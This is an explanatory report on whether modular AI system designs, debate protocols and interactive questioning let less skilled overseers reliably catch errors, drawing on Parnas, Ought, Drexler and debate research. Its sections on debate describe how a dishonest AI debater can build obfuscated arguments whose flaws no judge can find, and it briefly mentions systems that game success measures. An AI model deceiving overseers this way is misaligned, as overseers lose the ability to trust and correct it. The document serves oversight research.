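# Whether modular AI system architectures let less skilled overseers catch errors reliably

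## What modular design promises an overseer

A modular system consists of parts that each do one job and pass their results to one another in a fixed form. Engineers have built software and aircraft this way for decades. Many AI systems now also divide their work among several models and ordinary programs, and people can inspect what passes between them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, by the technology researcher Eric Drexler, goes further and calls such compound systems the dominant kind.

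Being able to inspect the steps of an AI system's work matters because these systems increasingly do work that the people responsible for them could not do themselves. A hospital manager who cannot redo a statistical review of forty drug trials can still check whether a number in it matches the table it was copied from. The hope is that enough small checks add up to a check of the whole, and that a weaker AI model could do them as well as a person could.

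### Modules, interfaces, specifications, overseers

A module is a part of a system that has one stated job and can be examined without examining the rest. Software engineers don't fully agree on a definition, and Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge (2023) collected several in *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding*. The international standard ISO 25010 defines modularity by how little a change to one component affects the others. Pfleeger's definition, which is more useful for checking work than for changing it, requires clear inputs, clear outputs and a clearly stated purpose. Tempero and colleagues also point out that no module can be fully independent, since parts that never interact do not make a system.

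The interface between two modules is everything one passes to the other, together with what each may assume about the other. People forget the assumptions, but the computer scientist David Parnas insisted on them in his 1971 paper *Information Distribution Aspects of Design Methodology*, which Adrian Colyer summarised in 2016. Parnas thought it dangerous to describe the connections between modules as just the data and control signals that pass between them. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing data across many machines, gave an example in a comment under Colyer's summary. Hadoop's file system happened to let several processes write to one output stream safely, although the official Java documentation did not require it. A database called HBase came to depend on this, but nobody had written the assumption down. HBase broke when Hadoop's developers added an encryption layer that lacked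 the property.

A specification states what a module must do, and someone can check the module's output against it. An overseer is the person or model that must decide whether the system's work is sound. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. On its account, catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the overseer can do anything about them. In the paper's worked example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, and the tool's overseers include a senior radiologist.

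A less skilled overseer, meaning a person or model that could not do the whole task or could not judge it unaided, is in a much worse position than that radiologist. Modular design promises to make errors so much easier to detect that a less capable overseer can catch them.

### Four things people call modular

The word covers at least four arrangements, and they give an overseer quite different things to look at.

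In a pipeline, separate models work in a fixed order. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, describes one in which a network turns a question into web searches, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and another condenses long answers into short ones. Developers train each network on its own examples, so each has a job that makes sense by itself.

A team of language-model agents has a looser structure, in which general-purpose models take on roles and exchange messages, often in plain English. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler proposes that some models draft plans, others criticise them, and others carry out limited pieces of the chosen plan. He warns that giving models separate tasks does not make their abilities narrower. One very capable model could fill every role, so an overseer who sees a model labelled "critic" learns its job but not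 the limits of what it can do.

Decomposition means splitting a task or an argument into smaller pieces that people or models do or check separately. When the pieces are sub-questions, the overseer inspects questions and answers, and the system may decide how to make the split as it works.

Finally, a single trained network can also have labelled parts. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a representation network, a dynamics network and a prediction network. Its developers trained all three jointly to win reward and stay consistent with each other. Ought points out that nothing in this training forces the dynamics network, despite its name, to capture anything a person would recognise as the game's dynamics. Ought expects the parts of a pipeline to lose their separate meanings too, once developers tune the whole pipeline to raise one overall score.

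### An example: answering a medical question

Suppose a patient asks whether a drug prevents strokes in people with mildly raised blood pressure. A four-module pipeline handles the question, much as in Ought's sketch of a literature review on iron supplements.

| Module | Receives | Passes on | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The question | A list of trials | Return every randomised trial of the drug published in a journal |
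| Extraction | The trial reports | Stroke rates with and without the drug | Copy the rates as printed |
| Calculation | Stroke rates | The size of the effect | Average the differences; work out how many people must take the drug to prevent one stroke |
| Writing | The size of the effect | A paragraph for the patient | State the result accurately in plain words |

In a hypothetical trial, 0.8 per cent of untreated patients had a stroke within a year, against 0.5 per cent of those on the drug. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, or 0.003, so about 333 people (1 ÷ 0.003) must take the drug for a year to prevent one stroke.

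Someone can spot a local error by looking only at the module that made it. If the extraction module misreads 0.5 as 0.2, the difference doubles to 0.6 points, the 333 people become 167, and the drug looks twice as effective as it is. Anyone who compares the trial report with the module's output can see the mistake without knowing any statistics.

An interface error appears only when someone compares two modules' assumptions. Suppose the extraction module passes on the rates 0.8 and 0.5 as printed in the report, where they are percentages, but whoever built the calculation module assumed that rates arrive as fractions, so it treats 0.8 as 80 per cent. It divides 1 by the difference, 0.3, and gets about 3. The patient is told that one stroke is prevented for every three people treated, which is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Yet the copied figures match the report and the arithmetic is correct.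 Checking the ratio of the two rates would not reveal the error either, because 0.5 divided by 0.8 is the same whether the numbers are percentages or fractions. A doctor would probably find "one in three" suspicious, but a layperson might not.

A system-level error is a bad overall result that occurs even though every module and interface meets its specification. For example, six of ten equally sized trials might find a reduction of 0.3 points while the other four find none. The manufacturer publishes the six in journals and leaves the other four in a regulator's files. The search module returns every published trial, as specified, and the later modules process those trials correctly. The average reduction is then 0.3 points, when all ten trials would give 0.18, and the answer is 333 people when it should be about 556. An overseer could read every intermediate result carefully and find nothing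 wrong, because none of them shows that trials are missing.

Which kind of error this is depends on the specification. If the search module had to return every trial ever run, the same omission would be the search module's own failure, and an overseer with a register of trials could catch it. But to write that requirement, someone needs the expert knowledge that companies sometimes leave unfavourable trials unpublished. A good specification can therefore reduce the skill the checker needs somewhat, but the person who writes it needs that skill instead.

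### Where the hope comes from

The oldest source is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). It lists comprehensibility among the expected benefits of modular programming, meaning that one should be able to study a system one module at a time. Parnas argued that the usual way of dividing a program into modules does not achieve this.

He took a small program that builds an index. It reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. He thought most programmers would write separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, and a fifth to run the others in sequence. But these modules share tables that only make sense to someone who knows how the other steps work, so a programmer must learn something about reading, rotating and sorting to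 understand the printing module.

Parnas's alternative was information hiding, in which each module hides one design decision from the others as far as possible. Only one module contains the details of how the computer stores the lines, and the other modules call it to get what they need, such as the third character of the second word. A programmer who changes the storage format has to change only that module, rather than every module as in the version built from processing steps. Parnas also judged this design easier to understand, but said that this judgment was subjective.

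He concluded that starting from a flowchart is almost always a mistake. The medical pipeline starts from one, and its interface error is the sort of trouble he had in mind, because the format of a stroke rate is exposed to two modules that both have to get it right. A design in his spirit would give the trial results to one module, which would answer requests such as "the risk in the treated group, as a fraction". That would be safer, though perhaps harder to explain to a lay overseer, who can easily follow the steps of searching, extracting, calculating and writing.

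Hiding information can also make a system harder to maintain. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss describe rebuilding the flight software of the A-7E, a US military aircraft. Earlier attempts at information hiding had produced systems of five to twenty modules, but this one would have hundreds. They realised that maintainers who didn't know the inside of most modules could have to search through many documents to find the relevant ones. They therefore wrote a guide, arranged as a tree, that leads readers to the relevant modules without making them read about the others. An overseer of a large AI system would need a similar guide.

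Parnas wrote for programmers, whereas Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment to explore whether people with little grasp of a problem might solve it together. Most people with fifteen minutes and a computer could not learn enough to answer a question about supersymmetry in physics. In the thought experiment, a person can delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes of their own. Every copy also gets a hundred assistants, and so on. Which questions would still be out of reach? Factored cognition is the proposal that hard thinking can be split into small tasks in this way, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. It is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's plan for training AI systems to imitate such a person with assistants. Ought later tried a version of factored cognition on arguments about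 film reviews.

Factored cognition relates to the distinction between supervising a machine's outcomes, by rewarding whatever gets good results, and supervising its process, by checking that each step is the right kind of step. Ought's example of trust in process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the modules, even though they hadn't watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought prefers to supervise process because the outcomes that matter most, such as the effects of a policy over decades, arrive too late to learn from, and because a system that optimises a measure of success may learn to game it. For instance, a medical system trained on patients' ratings could learn to sound reassuring. Process supervision requires steps that make sense on their own, which is why Ought's tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, treats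 splitting tasks as a prerequisite for supervising a language model's reasoning.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI as a great many services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* summarizes a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, unlike an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Drexler expects complex services to call on narrower ones, much as ordinary software does. He grants that neural networks may stay opaque inside and seeks control at their boundaries. Developers can decide what information each component receives, monitor what flows between components, and test each component separately before building it into anything. One of his principles, which is hard to dispute, is that a component cannot pass on information it does not have.

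### Three claims that need separate tests

Discussions of modular oversight tend to treat three claims as one.

Parnas claims that modularity reduces how much an overseer must read. This could be tested by timing overseers or counting the pages they read. The benefit doesn't depend on the overseer's skill, because experts save time too.

Another promised benefit is that modularity reduces the skill an overseer needs. This does not follow from having less to read, because a small question can still be hard. The literature review that Ought describes includes two yes-or-no questions about each study. One is whether the study is a randomised trial, which a careful reader can usually tell from the summary. The other is whether the risk of bias is acceptably low, which takes training to answer well. To test the claim, one would compare skilled and less skilled overseers on modular and non-modular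 versions of the same work and see whether modularity narrows the gap between them, since a design that helps both groups equally saves effort but does not replace skill.

The remaining claim is that modularity makes error detection reliable. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes a strong claim of this type about whole systems. It argues that trust can come from a system's structure, with competing proposals, critics and monitors, even if no single component is guaranteed to be reliable.

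Testing whether overseers catch errors reliably requires both their detection rate (the share of real errors they flag) and their false-alarm rate (the share of correct items they flag). Either number is of little use alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Suppose the extraction module produces 1,000 figures, of which 10 are wrong, and an overseer has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The overseer flags 9 of the wrong figures and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. About five in six flags are therefore mistaken, and someone, probably an expert, has to separate them from the correct ones.

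A detection rate also depends on which errors it counts. If 60 of 100 errors are local and 40 are interface or system-level errors, an overseer who inspects modules one at a time and catches 95 per cent of the local errors, but none of the others, finds 57 of the 100.

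## What theory says about checking a system piece by piece

An overseer usually has to decide whether to trust the whole system rather than a single module. When many small checks feed into that one decision, the two rates change, mostly for the worse.

### Adding up ten checks

In an example with invented numbers, an overseer checks each of a system's ten modules separately and rejects the system if any module looks wrong. Each check has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. All ten modules of a sound system pass with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the overseer rejects about 40 per cent of sound systems. With fifty modules, the overseer would reject about 92 per cent. Splitting a system into more modules therefore leads the overseer to reject more sound systems, unless the smaller checks are also more accurate.

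Now suppose that 30 of every 100 errors are interface errors. Checking single modules then finds only 63 errors, which is 90 per cent of the other 70. If the ten modules form a pipeline and the overseer also checks the nine joins between them just as accurately, detection returns to 90 per cent. However, nineteen checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would reject 62 per cent of sound systems.

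More checkers would help. If three people check each module and the majority decides, they catch 97 per cent of errors, since all three flag an error with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The group raises a false alarm only when at least two people wrongly flag the same sound module. This happens with 0.7 per cent of sound modules, so the group rejects only 7 per cent of sound ten-module systems.

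These figures hold only if the three checkers err independently, and they probably don't. People with the same gap in their training tend to miss the same things, and three copies of one AI model may be hardly better than one. Suppose that half of each checker's mistakes are shared by all three. Then all three miss 5 in 100 local errors, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not reduce that number. False alarms would also become more common again.

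| Checkers per module | Local errors found | All errors found, if 30% are interface errors | Sound systems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 63% | 40% |
| Three, independent | 97% | 68% | 7% |
| Three, sharing half their mistakes | 94% | 66% | 24% |

Voting also does little about interface errors, as the third column shows, because three people who each look at one module don't check how the modules work together. Engineers can avoid some of these problems when a program proves that modules which meet their specifications combine safely, but fallible checkers cannot.

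### Debate as a path through a large argument

An overseer who can look at all ten modules of a system still cannot look at every step of a billion-step argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting an opposing AI system choose which step the overseer sees. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

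Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow the one line of argument they think decides the matter, and the judge has to assess only its last step, without comparing the beaches, prices and weather of both places. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question.

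One theorem about debate between AI systems replaces the human judge with a program that must run in polynomial time, so its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system can give the judge a solution to check, the class becomes NP. With a debate of polynomially many turns between perfect players, it becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

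Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge has only had to do some addition and test one number for primality, whereas checking the claim unaided would have taken a million tests.

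So the judge needs only enough skill to check the last step, and Bob needs the skill to find it. This can work for interface errors as well. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to how a library function behaves. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can check the version number even if they could never have read the whole change.

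*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with people in all the roles, in which debaters found ways to cheat and the researchers added rules in response. Sometimes every claim in an argument was correct but the claims together suggested something false, so Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute which answer the claims supported, as they could any other claim. Other debaters used vague words early on and chose a convenient meaning later. Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to prevent this. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the debate since then. A lying debater then has to fix every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, which include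 problems whose answers have exponentially long proofs, as long as the judge could understand each step.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, and the theorem assumes he does.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit the limits of real debaters, a problem they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater makes a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the flaws.

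Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number has factors, but finding them is far harder, and much of the internet's encryption has relied on that difficulty. The judge asks whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, reports that the number fails, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows.

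1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, they could factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works. If the judge picks one of the dishonest debater's claims, the debaters can split it into smaller ranges, and keep splitting, until almost every range the judge might inspect contains no factor.

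Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge might learn that proofs about primality tests are easy to check and claims about factors are not. They worried more about a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F", exactly one of which is false. The debater then splits each of these claims the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false.

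A few random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, 50 random checks find the flaw 5 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes 950 checks. Sampling works much better on a robust argument, meaning one that could only be wrong if it had many flaws. With 60 flawed steps among the 1,000, the same 50 checks find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. A judge who samples can therefore trust short arguments and robust ones, but learns very little about a long argument that needs every step to be right.

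The human debates were about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had to get five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were less skilled overseers by design. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published several of these arguments as trees of claims. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to read every claim. The honest arguments looked the same. Two honest trees, each less than half complete, already had more than twenty claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

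This evidence is informal. Barnes and Christiano gave examples and their own judgment but no win rates, and some of the debaters had helped think through the rules. When a reader asked, they said they had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts to see if someone else could find the flaws. The evidence doesn't show how often obfuscation works, or whether it works outside physics, but it suggests that a more skilled judge would not be enough, because the honest debater knew more physics than the judge and could not find the flaws either.

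They also offered an explanation that applies to any plan for dividing expert work among lay checkers. Experts are often right to be 90 per cent confident in an answer even though they could not, in any reasonable time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. They rely on concepts that shorten the problem and that they trust from experience. When the argument is translated into small steps for outsiders, it can become so long and unfamiliar that the expert can no longer find a mistake in it. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can solve only problems in the complexity class MA, which are roughly those for which the debaters could have written down the whole argument for the judge to check.

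### A debate in which the critic need not find the flaw

The three researchers from the program-review example had earlier proposed a debate without splitting, in which the debaters write out the full argument. That defeats obfuscation but gives up the shortcut. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes their newer protocol, which keeps the splitting and changes what the critic has to do.

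1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into a few subclaims that together support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. He may let a probability depend on whether earlier subclaims hold.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and declares Bob's number for it too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim. Alice splits it and Bob gives probabilities for the parts. The judge compares what those probabilities imply with the number Bob gave a round earlier. If the earlier number was off in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap, and if it was off in the other direction she loses. "About right" earns her nothing.
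5. After several rounds a human judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice gains or loses by the gap between that verdict and Bob's last number.

Bob's score is the opposite of Alice's. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so the round that finally reveals Bob's errors counts for more than all earlier rounds combined.

In this kind of debate Alice has to find the flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the older kind Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range that must contain its smaller factor into ten equally likely intervals and asserts of each that it holds no factor. Bob gives each assertion a probability of 90 per cent, but treats them as dependent, so that all ten are never true together. Alice can pick an interval and say that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten the interval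 holds no factor and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it does and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and she can't do better without knowing where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. First, an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful, if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable in a sense explained below. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, a Bob with computing power comparable to hers can hold her reward close to zero when she lies. Training should then favour an Alice who tells the truth on all but a small fraction of questions. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a judge can't use it to decide who is right in a particular debate.

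Stability means that small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims do not add up to a large error about the main claim. The first version of the paper required the error about the main claim to be smaller than the largest error about any subclaim. A July 2026 revision uses ρ (rho), the largest factor by which errors can grow from one level to the next.

Suppose a main claim rests on nine subclaims, all true, and Bob is wrong by one percentage point about each. If the main claim needs all nine, he can be wrong about it by nine points, so ρ is 9. If it needs only a majority, five subclaims would have to be false together to make it false, so he can be wrong by at most 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 points, and ρ is 1.8. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, that gives 729 in the first case, which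 is also the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so the method saves nothing over reading everything. In the second case it gives about 6.

A pipeline is mostly like the first case. In the medical example, a mix-up between percentages and fractions ruined the answer even though the other modules worked perfectly. The trials being averaged are closer to the second case, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that researchers who combine studies typically drop them one at a time to see how much the conclusion changes. If this is right, redundancy gives an overseer the kind of argument that debate can handle efficiently, but modularity alone does not, since a system can have many modules and no redundancy.

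If an honest argument is unstable, Alice may not earn her reward even though she is right, but she still gains nothing by lying. In this report's terms, instability causes false alarms but doesn't reduce detection. That is a good way for a safety method to fail, as long as it doesn't reject most of the true answers people need.

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training still has to find him. The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the true answers. Bob's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits must stay small.

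Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried and failed to train such a pair using small language models of one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, the prover barely changed its behaviour, and its subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation, and it would be a weak one, because the models were tiny by current standards and the experiment contained no deliberately hidden flaws. Their result does show that the reward rules don't produce sensible decompositions on their own.

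### Objections to the stability condition

Barnes made the sharpest criticism, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She admired the mathematics but thought the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The first version's condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The 2026 definition can admit these arguments, but the drawback worked out above is about as limiting.

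Barnes added that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. An overseer could always reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look like them. That requires knowing whether the debaters could have found a flaw if there had been one. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and no one has measured that. Barnes also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

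Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an unstable argument becomes stable if each basic claim has enough independent pieces of evidence and the majority decides. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, and if someone uses the voting method, safety also depends on that independence. The three checkers with a shared blind spot had the same problem. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates how much correlation can weaken the method. If the errors of any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of just 0.01, then no number of pieces is worth more than 100 independent ones. If all the pieces rest on a single hidden assumption, extra pieces add nothing, and each piece still looks as reliable as before to anyone who checks it alone. The post's author is a newcomer who asked for corrections, but the arithmetic is standard.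 The drug trials show the same problem, since the six published trials agree with one another partly because the manufacturer chose which ones to publish.

One reader asked about systematic errors by human judges. If judges tended to rate pleasant claims as more probable, for instance, Alice could steer every debate towards such claims. Irving accepted that this can break the method, since even checking every branch would then give wrong answers. Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and does not hold if Alice is much stronger. The protocol therefore allows for a weak judge, but the critic has to be about as capable as the system being examined.

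### One person questioning one model

Most people who use an AI system have no second system arguing the other side, so they ask follow-up questions and decide whether to believe the answers. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning can justify accepting a claim. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering questions whose answers the verifier can check. The paper treats the language model as the prover and the person as a verifier who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes when checking.

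In the running example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and checks the schedule against the records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold. If the rounds run out before then, the organiser rejects the claim.

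The value of a passed check depends on *q*, the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly, and *c*, the lowest probability that the person does it properly. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). Multiplying these figures over the rounds gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model says. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly. Every extra round therefore makes it harder for a false claim to get through but gives a true claim another chance to fail. A review needs enough rounds to reject false claims reliably and few enough to accept true ones reliably, and sometimes no number of rounds does both.

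The schedule is such a case. If only one of its 100 requirements is violated, a random check exposes the conflict 1 per cent of the time. If the organiser carries out 90 per cent of checks properly, a false schedule passes each round with probability 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting it down to 5 per cent. Over that many rounds, the guaranteed chance that a sound schedule survives is practically zero. Going through the whole list twice would work better. It takes 200 checks and, if the second look is as careful as the first, misses a single conflict about 1 per cent of the time.

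Random checks work far better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large tables of numbers is a third table. A shortcut called Freivalds' check multiplies the tables by a random list of numbers and compares the results, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with doing the full multiplication by hand, given the same total effort. In their example, the person gets the full multiplication right 94 per cent of the time, which leaves a 6.2 per cent risk of accepting a wrong product, above their target of 5 per cent. The five checks reduce that risk to 3.3 per cent and still accept a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. But these figures come from assumptions about mental load. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed load of the full multiplication,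 it also meets their targets for rejecting wrong products and accepting correct ones, and it accepts correct products more often than the five checks do.

Their model is unusual in including a term for the overseer's expertise. People with more expertise can reliably carry out more demanding checks, so an expert may manage the whole multiplication and gain nothing from splitting it up, while a novice needs the small checks. Modular design would then narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled overseers, as it is meant to. For now, this result is a consequence of the formula they chose, which they call illustrative.

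The guarantees hold only under demanding conditions. Each check that counts must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers, so a question that only asks for clarification adds no evidence. The person may follow up suspicions freely, but must keep including checks with a known chance of exposing errors, such as random ones. The limit on the person's mistakes must hold even when the model presents accurate material in a way that makes the check harder, and an average success rate over many people doesn't establish that. The checks must also cover everything the claim depends on. In the medical pipeline, an overseer can meet the first condition by drawing a copied figure at random and comparing it with the trial report. Asking whether a trial has an acceptable risk of bias doesn't meet it, because nobody knows how often a lay question would expose a wrong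 answer. A random draw also can't include a trial that is missing from the list.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model played the verifier. The results varied by task and by pair of models. No people took part, and the value of *c* for a person questioning a model remains unknown.

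## Experiments with programmers of different skill

Researchers have run experiments since at least the early 1980s to see how much modules help programmers. Typically they write two or more versions of a program that do the same job but are structured differently. Each participant answers questions about one version or changes it. Only a few of these experiments measure how well people find errors, which is an overseer's main task, and only a few compare novices with experts.

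### Early results and a repeat that disagreed

Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, gave 48 experienced programmers a twenty-question quiz about a program. The program existed in eight versions, with four kinds of structure, each with and without comments. The four structures were a single block of code, code divided by function, what the researchers called "super" modularization, and abstract data types. An abstract data type bundles data with the operations that other code may perform on it, which is close to Parnas's information hiding.

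Woodfield and colleagues found that programmers who had the version with abstract data types did significantly better than those with any other structure. So the way the researchers divided the program mattered, as Parnas had argued, and not just whether they divided it. But if the programmers were split evenly, only six people had each version. All of them were also experienced, so we can't tell from the quiz whether a novice would have gained as much.

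In 1986 Korson and Vaishnavi published a much more striking result. They ran four experiments with sixteen people, seven from industry and nine students. *Replication's Role in Software Engineering* (Brooks, Roper and colleagues, 2008) describes one of the four, in which programmers had to change a shop's inventory and sales program. The modular version was about 1,000 lines long. Korson made the monolithic version by replacing every procedure call with the procedure's full text, which lengthened the program to about 1,400 lines. The change took 19.3 minutes on average in the modular version and 85.9 minutes in the monolithic one.

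*Modular vs. monolithic programs*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses the timings from all four experiments and finds that the effect of modularity was about twice as large as the differences between participants. This surprised the blogger, who had told audiences for years that no programming technique matters as much as who is using it.

Daly, Brooks and colleagues repeated the inventory experiment in *Verification of Results in Software Maintenance Through External Replication* (1994). The times were 48 minutes for the modular version and 59.1 minutes for the monolithic one, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had expected to confirm the original result easily, and Brooks and colleagues write that the result shocked them.

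Part of the explanation is probably bad luck. The researchers assigned people to versions at random, but all nine people with the monolithic program were among the twelve fastest on a warm-up task that everyone had done, so the better programmers had received the harder version. This would also help explain why Daly's students were slower than Korson's participants on the modular program but faster on the monolithic one, a puzzle the blogger raises. A generally weaker group should have been slower on both. If its strongest members all received the monolithic program, that could produce this pattern, though perhaps not such a large shift.

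The four slowest people with the modular program all tried to understand more of it than the change required. The two fastest with the monolithic program said afterwards that they had no real understanding of the code. Brooks and colleagues call changing code this way pragmatic maintenance, and they came to think it was more important to study than their original question. It also calls for caution in using these experiments as evidence about oversight, because a person can evidently change a program quickly and correctly without knowing whether the rest of it works.

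Korson's way of making the monolithic program may also have exaggerated the benefit, because few people would write a program like the one it produced. If three parts of a program call the same procedure, pasting in its text produces three copies, and a programmer who wants to change it must find them all.

Both experiments had too few participants to settle much. Disagreements like this one are common in the field. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of software experiments published between 1993 and 2002 that found only nine repeats by outside researchers, six of which failed to confirm the original result. The entry *A controlled experiment in maintenance* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists three repeats of an experiment that compared design patterns (standard ways of structuring code) with simpler solutions. Two gave mixed results and one failed.

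### A coffee machine built two ways

The best evidence about skill comes from *Evaluating the effect of a delegated versus centralized control style* (Arisholm and Sjøberg, 2004). The researchers hired 99 professional consultants for a day and asked them and 59 students to change a Java program of about 400 lines that runs a coffee vending machine. They prepared two versions of the program, which divide the work differently between classes, Java's nearest equivalent to modules.

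| Job | Class that does it in the centralised version | Class that does it in the delegated version |
|---|---|---|
| Take the customer's choice and coordinate payment | FrontPanel | FrontPanel |
| Know which drinks are available | FrontPanel | ProductRegister |
| Know the price of a drink | FrontPanel | Product |
| Know what goes into a drink | FrontPanel | Recipe |
| Tell the dispensers what to release | FrontPanel | Recipe |

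The centralised version has seven classes, one of which contains most of the logic, while the delegated version has twelve, each with a small job. Experts strongly prefer the delegated version. In his lecture slides on the series of experiments, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, Arisholm quotes the software designer Rebecca Wirfs-Brock, who says delegated control "feels like object design at its best". Another designer, Alistair Cockburn, warned that even a typing error in the main object of the centralised coffee machine could damage many modules.

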